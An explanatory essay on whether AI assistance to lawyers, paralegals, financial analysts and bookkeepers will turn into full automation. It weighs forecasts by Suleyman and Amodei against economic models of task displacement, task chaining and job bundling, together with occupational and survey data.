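# Will AI Assistance for Desk Workers Give Way to Full Automation? The Arguments and the Evidence from Law, Finance and Accounting

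## Assistance, automation and exposure in desk work

Language models are AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that can read, draft, calculate and operate other software on request. Lawyers, financial analysts and accountants now use them for part of their daily work. A paralegal, who does legal work under a lawyer's supervision, can give a model a folder of contracts and get a summary with the unusual clauses marked. A financial analyst can have a model build the first version of a spreadsheet that values a company. A bookkeeper can have one match invoices to orders and review only the invoices that don't match. In each case a person still starts the work, checks it and is responsible for the result.

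People disagree about what will happen to desk workers who use AI as it improves. Some expect AI to help them only briefly before doing the work alone, and others expect people to stay in the work for good. Many livelihoods depend on the answer. The United States had 376,200 paralegals in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a page in the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations. O*NET OnLine also lists 1,613,400 bookkeeping clerks, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, and 368,500 financial and investment analysts. The government projects little or no change in the number of paralegals by 2034, a decline for bookkeeping clerks, and faster-than-average growth of 5% to 6% for the analysts.

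### Tasks and jobs

A task is one activity within a job, such as reviewing a contract or reconciling an account. A job, or occupation, is the set of tasks that an employer hires one person to do. The U.S. Department of Labor's O*NET database uses this distinction, describing each occupation with a list of short task statements. The 2020 edition had lists for 923 occupations, and most studies of how AI could affect work start from them.

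The table below condenses the lists for five occupations. The lawyers' tasks come from West Virginia University's *Example Career*, a careers page that reproduces O*NET's list. O*NET does not divide the tasks into these two columns.

| Occupation | Work on documents, data and figures | Work with people, places or formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Interpret laws and rulings; predict outcomes from precedent; draft wills, contracts and briefs; search legal records | Interview clients and witnesses; negotiate settlements; argue motions in court; supervise legal assistants |
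| Paralegal | Draft and edit legal documents; research statutes and decisions; summarise records; organise files and exhibits | Meet clients; call on witnesses to testify; coordinate the delivery of subpoenas; inventory property for estates |
| Accountant or auditor | Prepare and examine financial statements; reconcile accounts; compute taxes; compare budgets with actual costs | Interview workers; inspect cash and inventory; recommend changes to management; direct audits |
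| Bookkeeping clerk | Record and classify transactions; check postings; reconcile bank records; match invoices to orders; prepare payroll | Receive and bank cash and checks; answer telephones |
| Financial analyst | Value securities; apply financial models; forecast business conditions; prepare the materials for deals | Advise clients on raising capital; visit company facilities; win new clients; train junior staff |

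The lists overlap. Lawyers and paralegals both draft contracts and wills, and accountants and bookkeepers both reconcile accounts. A firm can therefore move a task from one job to another without new technology, and a firm that brings in AI may well move tasks between jobs at the same time. One of the lawyers' listed tasks, supervising legal assistants, would disappear if a firm no longer employed any.

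The task lists also understate how much of the work involves talking to people. In O*NET's surveys, 75% of paralegals reported face-to-face discussions every day. Among bookkeeping clerks, whose task list is the most clerical of the five, 66% reported constant contact with others and 86% reported speaking on the telephone daily.

O*NET has other weaknesses that carry over into any estimate of AI's effect based on its task lists. Each statement counts as one task whatever its size. For paralegals, filing pleadings with a court clerk is one entry, and so is preparing, editing or reviewing every kind of legal document. The database rates how important, relevant and frequent each task is, but frequency doesn't show how many hours a task takes. Some entries are old. The list for bookkeeping clerks still includes operating typewriters and comparing computer printouts with journals kept by hand.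 O*NET is also revised piecemeal. Its 31.0 release updated the task ratings of 205 occupations, less than a quarter of the total, and the profile of financial analysts remains incomplete.

### Assistance, automation and exposure

Assistance, which economists often call augmentation, means that AI does part of a task while a person directs, checks or finishes it. Automation means that AI does the whole task, and a person at most accepts the result. In contract review, the model assists if a paralegal checks its summary against the contracts, corrects it and sends it on. The firm has automated the review if the contracts go straight to the model and the lawyer accepts the summary without checking it.

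The same use of AI can assist one worker and take a task away from another. A lawyer who once asked a paralegal for a research memo may now draft it with a model and check it personally. This is assistance for the lawyer, who still directs and checks the task, but the paralegal has lost it.

Exposure is an estimate of whether AI could make a task much faster at equal quality. Researchers score each task, usually from O*NET's task statements, and average the scores over an occupation. Because exposure estimates only what is technically possible, a high score doesn't show whether the time saved would come from assistance or automation, whether anyone uses the tool, or what an employer does with the hours it frees.

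Radiology is the standard example of why exposure to AI shouldn't be read as a forecast of lost jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 article, revisits a prediction that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made ten years earlier. Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five or perhaps ten years. AI did spread through the field, and the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the report. An ageing population also raised the demand for scans, so the case proves less than people sometimes assume, but it does show that a profession can grow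 while AI enters its central task.

The economist Joshua Gans gives a starker example from desk work in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He starts from a remark that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made in May 2026: if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. A lawyer in that position might spend the day on strategy and understanding clients, and become far more productive. Or there might be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers doing it.

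Total employment in law depends on the number of matters multiplied by the hours lawyers spend on each. Suppose a matter takes a lawyer ten hours and AI takes over nine of them. If the number of matters stays the same and lawyers spend only the remaining hour on each, the profession needs a tenth of its former hours. If lower fees bring in three times as many matters, and lawyers use some of the freed time to spend two hours on each, they work six hours for every ten they worked before, and employment falls by 40%. With five times as many matters at two hours each, employment stays the same.

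A job with 90% exposure may survive intact, but only if increases in the number of matters and in the hours spent on each together make up a factor of ten. At 50% exposure, they need only make up a factor of two. Exposure is not a forecast, but that is less reassuring the higher the exposure is.

Automation can also change wages and the expertise a job requires. Gans discusses an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that the effects depend on whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. Software that takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping leaves the exceptions, the problem-solving and the conversations with clients. The job becomes harder, fewer people qualify for it, and wages may rise while employment falls. When technology removes the most demanding part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while wages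 fall.

### How automation changes the demand for labour

Economists usually analyse these effects with a task-based model. In the version in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), production requires many tasks, and firms allocate each one to either labour or capital, meaning machines and software. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this allocation the task content of production. Technology can shift it towards either labour or capital.

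A hypothetical bookkeeping firm charges $100 for a month's accounts, of which $80 pays wages and $20 pays for software and other capital. It buys an AI system that does half of the staff's work. Capital now does work that labour did, which is called the displacement effect. Wages per set of accounts fall to $40. If the system adds $5 to other costs, the firm can charge $65. Labour's share of the value falls from 80% to about 62%, and in the model automation always lowers that share.

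The number of bookkeepers then depends on customers. Accounts at $65 attract some businesses that would not pay $100, and serving them takes staff. This gain in work from lower costs is called the productivity effect. Here the firm must sell twice as many accounts to keep its whole staff, but its price falls by only 35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation may therefore reduce the demand for labour even as it raises productivity. Staff fare worst when an AI system does the work only slightly more cheaply than people, because they lose the tasks and prices hardly fall.

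Labour can also gain tasks. Someone may have to design the new workflow, handle the accounts the system gets wrong, or sell advice the firm never had time to give. When people have a comparative advantage in these new tasks, labour returns to production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both labour's share and the demand for labour. History gives good reason to take it seriously. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

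In the model, the gains need not match the losses. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Productivity per worker rises, employment falls, and shoppers buy no more groceries than before. When mechanised looms spread in the early nineteenth century, the wages and employment of hand-weavers fell sharply. Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their data predate today's language models, so they cannot settle what will happen in law or accounting. The model is useful here for identifying the quantities that matter: how much work AI displaces, how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and how many new tasks go to people.

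### Three meanings of "transitional"

The claim that AI assistance is transitional can mean any of three things. The narrowest claim, about tasks, is that AI will come to do alone what it now helps with, so that no paralegal checks the contract summary and no bookkeeper looks over the matched invoices. A wider claim, about occupations, is that employers will stop hiring paralegals or bookkeepers. The widest, about total demand, is that firms and clients will pay for fewer hours of professional labour overall, whatever the workers' job titles.

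In Tawil's account, the people most alarmed about AI and jobs believe that AI will be able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade. They also believe that employers will adopt it quickly and lay off large numbers of people, and that too few new jobs will appear for them. Their conclusion depends on all of these claims, but evidence about what AI can do bears directly only on the first.

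Suppose the claim about tasks comes true for paralegals, and AI drafts documents, does legal research and summarises records without help. Clients would still want to meet someone, witnesses would need persuading to testify, and somebody would have to list the contents of a dead client's house. A firm might keep its paralegals for this work and give each of them more cases. It might instead pass the work to its lawyers, and then the occupation would disappear even though people still did several of its tasks. The choice depends largely on how costly it is to separate those tasks from the rest of the job, which measures of AI's drafting ability don't capture.

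Total demand for professional labour could still hold up. Cheaper legal work may bring in people who now go without a lawyer, and firms may need staff to direct AI systems, give them feedback and check their output. Tawil reports that even alarmed observers expect such teams in the short term, above all in high-stakes fields like law, medicine and finance. Paralegal work might shrink while the hours worked by lawyers and people in new roles grow by as much. An individual paralegal could find this outcome as hard as mass unemployment, which is a reason to distinguish claims about particular occupations from claims about total demand for labour.

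Demand for labour can fall even when AI only assists workers. A lawyer who drafts a research memo with a model and checks every line has automated nothing, yet the firm buys fewer paralegal hours. Similarly, one kiosk attendant remains where four people used to work. Evidence that people are still involved in the work therefore doesn't show that the number of workers has stayed the same.

The three claims do converge as AI takes over more of the work. To preserve employment, the total amount of work, through more matters or more care on each, must grow tenfold if people still do one hour in ten, and a hundredfold if they do one in a hundred. If people do none of the work, extra demand for legal work gives lawyers nothing to do, and only tasks that do not yet exist could employ them.

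## The case that assistance is a temporary stage

Most people who expect AI to take over desk work agree that for now it mainly assists workers. They disagree about how long this stage will last, and some have greatly shortened their forecasts.

### Who expects it, and how soon

Mustafa Suleyman has changed his forecast the most. In January 2024 Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI. *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (Daniel, 2024) reported that he expected AI to make people smarter and more productive "for the next couple decades". He called its effect after that an open question, but warned that the market, left to itself, would use AI to replace labour.

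By February 2026, when Suleyman led AI at Microsoft, his estimate had shortened from two decades to 12 to 18 months, a period that ends between February and August 2027. He told the Financial Times that AI would by then fully automate most of the tasks people do "sitting down at a computer". The Decoder quotes the statement in *Microsoft AI CEO*, and his first examples are lawyers and accountants. His forecast was about tasks and gave no figure for jobs, although the headline of Angelo's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (2026) extends it to all white-collar work.

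In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He gives a wide range because he thinks that AI more capable than everyone may be only a year or two away, but that many firms will take years to adopt it.

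In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, offers a slower version. Leicht argues that people who expect ordinary automation and people who expect mass displacement may both be right, one after the other. At first, AI agents do some narrow tasks better or more cheaply than people. People manage the agents and do what the agents can't, cheaper work attracts more customers, and new jobs appear. Mass displacement begins only when AI is autonomous enough to leave people no tasks in the fields where it works well, and works well in so many fields that displaced workers have nowhere to go. Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the two phases, because it is hard to train AI for vague and varied work, the physical world is hard for AI to deal with, and voters will resist.

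If Leicht is right, stable employment in the next few years will be weak evidence about what comes later. He acknowledges that people who fear mass displacement will look wrong throughout the first phase, whether or not they are. This also makes his view hard to refute in the meantime. Figures on how much work AI does from start to finish would help more than employment totals, and Leicht wants governments to collect them and to require AI companies to publish more of their own.

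Suleyman and Amodei sell the technology whose effects they predict. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and a customer who believes AI will soon do an accountant's tasks has a reason to buy now. But self-interest doesn't fully explain such predictions. Amodei also calls for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and Angelo notes that Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expects AI to halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States.

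Amodei's past predictions are a better guide to his reliability than his motives are. Fortune (2026) judges that he has been largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities, but less accurate about the effects. Early in 2025, for example, he said that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, which turned out to be largely true at Anthropic. But Anthropic's engineers build the model they use, an advantage that law firms don't have.

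### What the argument needs

Amodei uses the history of farming to explain how automation usually proceeds. Better ploughs made farm workers more productive, and their wages rose. Seed drills and threshing machines then took over whole parts of the job, and wages kept rising because each hour of the remaining work produced more. Farm employment fell steeply only when tractors and combine harvesters did almost everything. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and a low single-digit percentage do now. By analogy, rising pay among lawyers who use AI wouldn't show that their jobs were safe.

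Farm workers and their children found other jobs, but Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against the same outcome this time. He points out that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, a graduate could move to another, but AI is advancing in all of them at once. He also expects AI to be good at the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. If he is right, the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which workers gain new tasks, would be weak or absent.

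For a single profession, the argument depends on three claims. The first is that AI will keep improving until it can do the work alone. The second is that, as AI improves, the person will contribute less to the joint result and eventually nothing. The third is that firms will then replace the person with AI because it is cheaper.

### Rising ability

Suleyman bases his forecast on the rapid growth of computing power, while Amodei relies more on AI's progress in software development. Amodei writes that in two years models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

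When people point to AI's present weaknesses, Amodei replies that developers remove them. After each release, companies measure where the model fails and customers report further failures. Developers then collect tasks that show these weaknesses and train the next model on them. Older machines left lasting gaps for people to fill. A machine that made widgets, for example, still needed someone to load the raw material, and one worker could load enough for a hundred times the previous output. Gaps in AI's abilities protect workers much less if they last only until the next release.

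Software may be a misleading guide to other desk work, however. A developer can run code against tests within seconds and train a model on the results at enormous scale. Nobody can find out so quickly whether a settlement offer was wise or a valuation sound. Leicht makes a related point about cost: developers must build expensive practice environments for this kind of work, and he is unsure whether they would earn the money back on the "last mile" of some jobs. Bookkeeping is closer to software in this respect, since a bank reconciliation either balances or doesn't. If ability keeps rising, I would therefore be unsurprised

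 to see models finish whole bookkeeping tasks well before they can handle legal advice alone.

### The person's shrinking contribution

Amodei compares present-day work with AI to a period in chess when "centaurs", teams of a person and a program, could beat both the best players and the best programs. Some players began to compete this way after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The programs then improved until the person added nothing. If the comparison holds, a lawyer and a model may do better together than either does alone, but the advantage may be short-lived.

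A hypothetical example from contract review shows how a person's checks can stop helping as the model improves, even if the person's skill stays the same. A model labels 1,000 clauses as standard or unusual and gets 950 right. A paralegal who checks the labels catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly changes 1% of the correct labels. That corrects 30 labels and introduces about 10 new errors, so the pair gets about 970 right. A later model gets 990 right. The same paralegal now corrects 6 labels and again introduces about 10 errors, so the pair gets about 986 right, which is worse than the model alone. With these figures, the paralegal stops helping once the model is right about 98.4% of the time. A careful paralegal would learn to overrule the model less often, but then the firm would be paying for checks that change very little.

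Chess differs from professional work in ways that weaken the comparison. The rules of chess define who has won, and both players can see the whole board. A client may care more about ending a dispute quickly than about winning it, and may leave the most important fact out of the file. A lawyer can find this out in conversation, which is a contribution with no equivalent in chess. Nobody has to answer to a client when a chess program blunders, either.

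Amodei doubts that such human contact will protect many jobs, though he is less certain of this than of his other arguments. He notes that companies already use AI widely for customer service, and that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude, Anthropic's model, had a better bedside manner than her care providers. This is a single anecdote from the head of the company that sells Claude, but it is a fair reason not to assume that clients will always prefer a person.

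Professional chess has survived because spectators want to watch people play. Some clients may likewise want a negotiator or adviser to be human, but few will care whether a person matches their invoices. Invoice matching also has answers that someone can check. The chess comparison is therefore most convincing for routine accounting work and least convincing for advice.

### When a firm stops checking each step

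A firm can remove people from most of a piece of work long before AI is reliable enough to go unchecked. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using a model that treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it and a person can review the output (assistance), or AI can do it and pass the output straight to another AI step (automation). A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in one reviewed step. For instance, AI might find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and a data scientist might review only the report.

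Suppose a person needs *t* minutes to instruct AI and review one attempt at a step, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Repeating the step until it succeeds takes 1/*q* attempts on average, or *t*/*q* minutes. In a chain, the person reviews only the last step, so each attempt takes only that step's *t* minutes, but it succeeds only if AI gets every step right. If failures are independent, the probability of success is the product of all the steps' probabilities, and the chain takes on average the last step's *t* divided by that product. Adding an earlier step to the chain therefore adds no review time per attempt, but it makes failure more likely.

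In a hypothetical example, an accountant uses AI to prepare monthly accounts in five steps: importing the transactions, classifying them, matching the invoices, reconciling the bank account and drafting the summary. The accountant can spend 10 minutes checking each step and have AI redo any that fail, or spend 15 minutes checking the finished accounts and have AI redo all five steps if anything is wrong. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, checking every step takes an average of about 56 minutes (50/0.9), including rechecks. All five steps succeed together 59% of the time, so checking only the finished accounts takes an average of about 25 minutes (15/0.59). The table shows the accountant's expected minutes at other levels of reliability.

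| Chance that AI gets a step right | Five checks of 10 minutes | One check of 15 minutes | One check of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71 | 89 | 59 |
| 80% | 63 | 46 | 31 |
| 90% | 56 | 25 | 17 |
| 95% | 53 | 19 | 13 |

At 70% reliability, the accountant spends less time overall by checking each step. The single 15-minute check takes less time overall once reliability reaches about 74%. If reliability rises from 70% to 90%, an accountant who still checks every step saves 15 minutes, while one who switches to the single check saves 46. A modest gain in reliability can therefore move the first four steps from assistance to automation.

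Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, which would be 10 minutes here instead of 15. The table's last column uses their assumption, and a single check then gives a shorter total time than five separate ones even at 70% reliability. Two checks, one after the second step and one after the fifth, would shorten the total further at that level, to about 50 minutes. Under their assumption, the number of checks that minimizes total time falls from five to one as reliability rises from 50% to about 75%. The 15-minute check seems more realistic for accounts, because a careful reviewer will want to trace some of the figures behind the summary.

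The model also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure and that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. If AI misreads a contract the same way every time, rerunning the chain won't help, and a person checking the early steps would have prevented the wasted attempts. A reviewer who misses an error passes it on to the client, and the model includes no penalty for this.

In another of the paper's examples, the same kind of switch removes an expert. One step is quick for an expert but hard for AI, and the next is slow, unskilled and easy for AI. Demirer and colleagues measure cost as skill multiplied by time, and by hand the two steps cost 18 units. As AI improves, the firm first uses it to assist with the second step, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5. Then the firm has AI do both steps in one chain, overseen by a single low-skilled worker, and the cost falls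 steeply towards 2. At the point of the switch, AI gets the expert's step right only about one time in five, but the firm can still drop the expert because a low-skilled worker can keep asking until the result is right. This works only if that worker can tell when the result is right, which in law or valuation often requires the expert's knowledge.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Demirer and colleagues imagine a ten-step job in which half the steps are easy for AI and half are very hard. Each step takes 5 minutes by hand, or 1 minute to delegate and check. If easy and hard steps alternate, the worker delegates the five easy ones separately and the job takes 30 minutes. If the easy steps come first, the worker can delegate them as one chain in 1 minute, and the job takes 26. Exposure scores would be the same in both cases. The paper holds the order fixed, but a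 real firm could rearrange the work to create longer chains.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET's task lists with 2025 records of the tasks people brought to Claude. O*NET doesn't list tasks in working order, so they had a language model arrange them. Tasks that people did with AI were next to each other more often than in 1,000 random reshufflings. After adjusting for differences between kinds of work, they also found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did.

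These results support the idea that AI use spreads between neighbouring tasks, but they provide little evidence about the switch to automation. The average run of neighbouring AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, so more than half of the runs were single tasks. The main tests also count assisted and automated tasks together. When Demirer and colleagues looked at automation alone, the effects were smaller and often statistically insignificant. The records may understate automation, however. Leicht objects that Anthropic's figures leave out business use and so overrepresent people working with a chatbot.

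Even when the model is most favourable to automation, a person remains at the end of every chain but spends much less time on each client.

### Whether firms would drop the person

Firms may be slow to make the change even when it would be profitable. Angelo reports that in 2025 lawyers, accountants and auditors were still trying out AI on targeted tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity. Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but thinks the delay will "merely buy us time". He says that businesses are adopting AI much faster than they adopted any earlier technology. Where established firms hesitate, he expects start-ups to help them adopt it or to take their customers with far fewer staff. Such competitors can enter bookkeeping easily, but licensing rules make it harder for them to enter law and auditing.

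Economists have another reason to expect people to keep some work. Even if AI were better at everything, it would be efficient for people to do the work where their disadvantage is smallest, a principle called comparative advantage. Amodei answers that the principle stops holding when the gap is very large, because even tiny costs of dealing with people exceed what they add. Suppose a model drafts a research memo for $1, and a junior lawyer needs ten more minutes of a partner's explanation than the model does. If the partner's time costs $300 an hour, those minutes cost $50, so the partner wouldn't use the junior lawyer even for free. The example assumes the firm can buy as much AI work as it wants. If computing power were scarce, AI's owners would reserve it for the most valuable uses and leave other work to people. Leicht expects AI to take that work too, because developers can copy agents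 at will and the cost of running them keeps falling, while wages can fall only so far.

### What economists and AI insiders expect

Few people forecast an early end to assistance, and a survey shows how far their views are from those of other specialists. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with proven accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked how likely AI was to reach each of three levels by 2030, counting a capability only if AI would be as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents also forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025.

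The table shows the economists' answers. The participation forecasts come from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, which draws them from the survey's detailed results.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Assists people; handles half of freelance software jobs that take an expert a day | 38.6% | 59.2% |
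| Moderate | Collaborates with people; handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all paralegals and clerical workers | 14.0% | 55.0% |

The rapid scenario comes closest to what Suleyman expects by 2027, and the economists give it a one-in-seven chance by 2030. The AI specialists expect similar progress, giving the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, compared with the economists' 61%. But they expect larger economic effects. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for US economic growth in the late 2040s is 5.3% a year, compared with the economists' 3.5%. Amodei has suggested that 10% to 20% may be possible.

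Some of the capability forecasts may already be too low. By late 2026 models often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which is roughly the level the slow scenario assumes for 2030. But faster progress would change the economists' forecasts less than one might expect. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variance in the survey's forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), and most of the rest comes from disagreement about what the same AI would do to the economy. In the rapid scenario, economists think labor force participation could plausibly be anywhere from 45.5% to 61% by 2050.

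The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons for expecting modest effects. They point out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, that human labour remains a bottleneck in many sectors, and that chips, power plants and data centres take years to build. The respondents may not be typical, however. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

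National forecasts are also too broad to show what will happen to particular occupations. In the rapid scenario, the economists attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. One percentage point of participation is about 2.76 million people, and the United States has about 2 million paralegals and bookkeeping clerks combined. If they all lost their jobs and none looked for another, participation would fall by only about 0.7 points.

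## The case that people stay because jobs are bundles of tasks

Suleyman's forecast is about tasks, and Amodei's forecast of lost entry-level jobs assumes that jobs disappear when AI can do their tasks. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong dispute that assumption in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* and in a formal model. They argue that employers and clients usually buy a bundle of tasks from one person, and that AI that can do one of those tasks replaces the person only if the task is easy to separate from the rest.

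### Weak and strong bundles

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can help a worker with one task, or it can do that task alone while the worker does the other. The bundle is weak if the tasks are easy to separate, and AI then takes over one of them. In a strong bundle the tasks are hard to separate, so the worker keeps both and uses AI to do one of them better.

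Suppose a tax adviser costs $60 an hour and spends an hour preparing each client's return and an hour giving advice. With AI's help, preparation takes 40 minutes, so each client costs $100 instead of $120. If the AI instead prepared the return alone, the adviser would have to learn from the finished return what they would have learned by preparing it. If that takes 10 minutes, each client costs $70, and the firm separates the tasks. If it takes 70 minutes, each client costs $130, and the adviser keeps both. Separating the tasks saves money whenever catching up takes less than 40 minutes. The AI is equally good at preparing returns in every case, so an exposure score would be the same.

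In a weak bundle, the worker sells a smaller part of the service and earns a smaller share of what the client pays. Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces workers in weak bundles once demand is inelastic enough, meaning that lower prices attract few extra customers. The tax firm that separates the tasks needs 71% more clients to keep all its advisers busy. In a strong bundle, the worker stays on each case and keeps the larger share of the revenue, but the firm may still need fewer workers. The assisted adviser spends 100 minutes on a client instead of 120, so the firm needs 20% more clients to avoid cutting hours.

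In *The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano names three traits that make a bundle of tasks harder to split. The first is unpredictable demand. A customer's routine question may turn out to involve a delicate problem, and passing the customer back and forth between AI and a person is expensive. Wu visited a Chinese customer service company that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents, partly because such handovers cost too much. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. The third is that it may be hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result, which matters when someone has to take legal responsibility.

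Garicano treats a bookkeeping clerk's recording and reconciling as a weak bundle, and an accountant's work, which includes interpreting tax law for a particular client and signing audits that banks rely on, as a strong one. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%, yet the United States now has 1.6 million. The government projects that by 2034 there will be 5% more accountants and auditors and 6% fewer bookkeeping clerks. The survival of accountants is good evidence against treating exposure to automation as a forecast of job losses. The projections are weaker evidence for the bundle theory because they are also forecasts.

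Travel agents show how an occupation with a weak bundle of tasks can lose most of its jobs. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, according to Silicon Continent. The remaining agents sell planning and personal service. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, though some of that rise may only reflect the lowest-paid agents leaving. Either way, the job losses make this a discouraging example for bookkeepers.

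Garicano, Li and Wu regard unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation itself. They extend Ronald Coase's 1937 theory that firms exist because coordinating through markets is costly. They argue that jobs combine different tasks for the same reason, and that AI can make coordination cheaper. Suppose that new software writes the tax adviser a good briefing on each return, cutting the time needed to catch up from 70 minutes to 30. Separating the tasks now costs $90 per client, compared with $100 with assistance. The firm splits the job even though AI has become no better at preparing returns.

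As AI takes over one part of a job after another, little of the job may remain. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk in an online series based at Princeton, says that more people can then do the remaining work, so workers lose the extra pay that their scarce skills used to earn. A strong bundle therefore lasts only while its tasks are costly to separate, and developers have every reason to reduce that cost.

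### The autonomy threshold and the three tiers

*Messy Jobs* defines the autonomy threshold as the level of ability at which AI can do a piece of work without a person. AI below the threshold makes workers more productive, as cruise control helps a driver, while AI above it can replace them, as a self-driving car does. The threshold is higher for messier work, which combines many tasks or depends on relationships. A model can therefore improve for years without replacing anyone in a messy job, then replace people quickly once it crosses the threshold.

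Garicano, Li and Wu sort jobs into three tiers. The first covers clean tasks with verifiable results, where the price of the work collapses once AI crosses the threshold, unless growing demand, regulation or a preference for human work protects it. Jobs in the second tier survive as strong bundles, and those in the third rest on authority, initiative and relationships. Garicano's examples, which the journalist Peter Coy reports in *May Your Job Be Messy*, place a junior lawyer drafting a routine clause in the first tier. The table extends this reasoning to other desk work.

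| Tier | Legal work | Financial work | Accounting work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, checkable tasks | Drafting routine clauses; searching records | Filling in a standard valuation model | Recording transactions; matching invoices |
| Strong bundles | Advising a client throughout a dispute | Assessing a company and defending the assessment to clients | Interpreting tax law for a client; carrying out an audit |
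| Authority and relationships | Running a practice and keeping its clients | Winning and leading deals | Directing a company's finances |

One occupation can span all three tiers. A financial analyst who mostly fills in models is in a weaker position than one who visits companies and advises clients, although O*NET gives both the same task list. Paralegals are hard to place because one who guides frightened witnesses through a case may have a strong bundle, while one who summarises records all day does not.

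Messy work doesn't by itself protect a job. Coy reports Garicano's example of a front-desk receptionist. Every visitor wants something different, but most requests need little thought, so a kiosk may be able to handle them. By the same logic, a paralegal may get little protection from coordinating the delivery of subpoenas, even though that work is messy.

The third tier depends on what economists call residual decision rights, the authority to settle whatever contracts leave open. If marketing, engineering and finance all want the same money, somebody must decide who gets it. Garicano argues that people accept such decisions only from someone they trust and can hold to account, and that AI has no such standing. He concedes that AI could in principle gain that standing if societies built the legal institutions for it. But few lawyers or accountants spend most of their time on decisions like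 these, so the third tier can't provide work for everyone who leaves the first.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) explains why autonomy matters more than ability. While computing power is scarce, people are worth employing because they save computing power. If it becomes plentiful but every problem still needs a person, all income goes to people. Pay differences narrow, however, because free, capable AI makes expert knowledge less valuable. If computing power is plentiful and AI is also autonomous, everyone who knows less than AI loses work. Those who know more handle the exceptions, and fewer people do this as AI improves.

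Radiology is Garicano's main example of AI that is capable but not autonomous. By 2017 an AI system had beaten radiologists on some tests of reading X-rays. But scans vary more in hospitals than in tests, and liability also keeps a person involved in every case. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. An economist quoted in the article expects most jobs to stay reasonably safe unless AI leaps to something like general human ability.

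Radiologists still read the scans, so their prosperity shows what happens below the threshold, but not whether their other tasks would support the profession if AI read the scans alone. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that earlier technology gave radiologists better images to interpret, whereas AI is beginning to interpret them.

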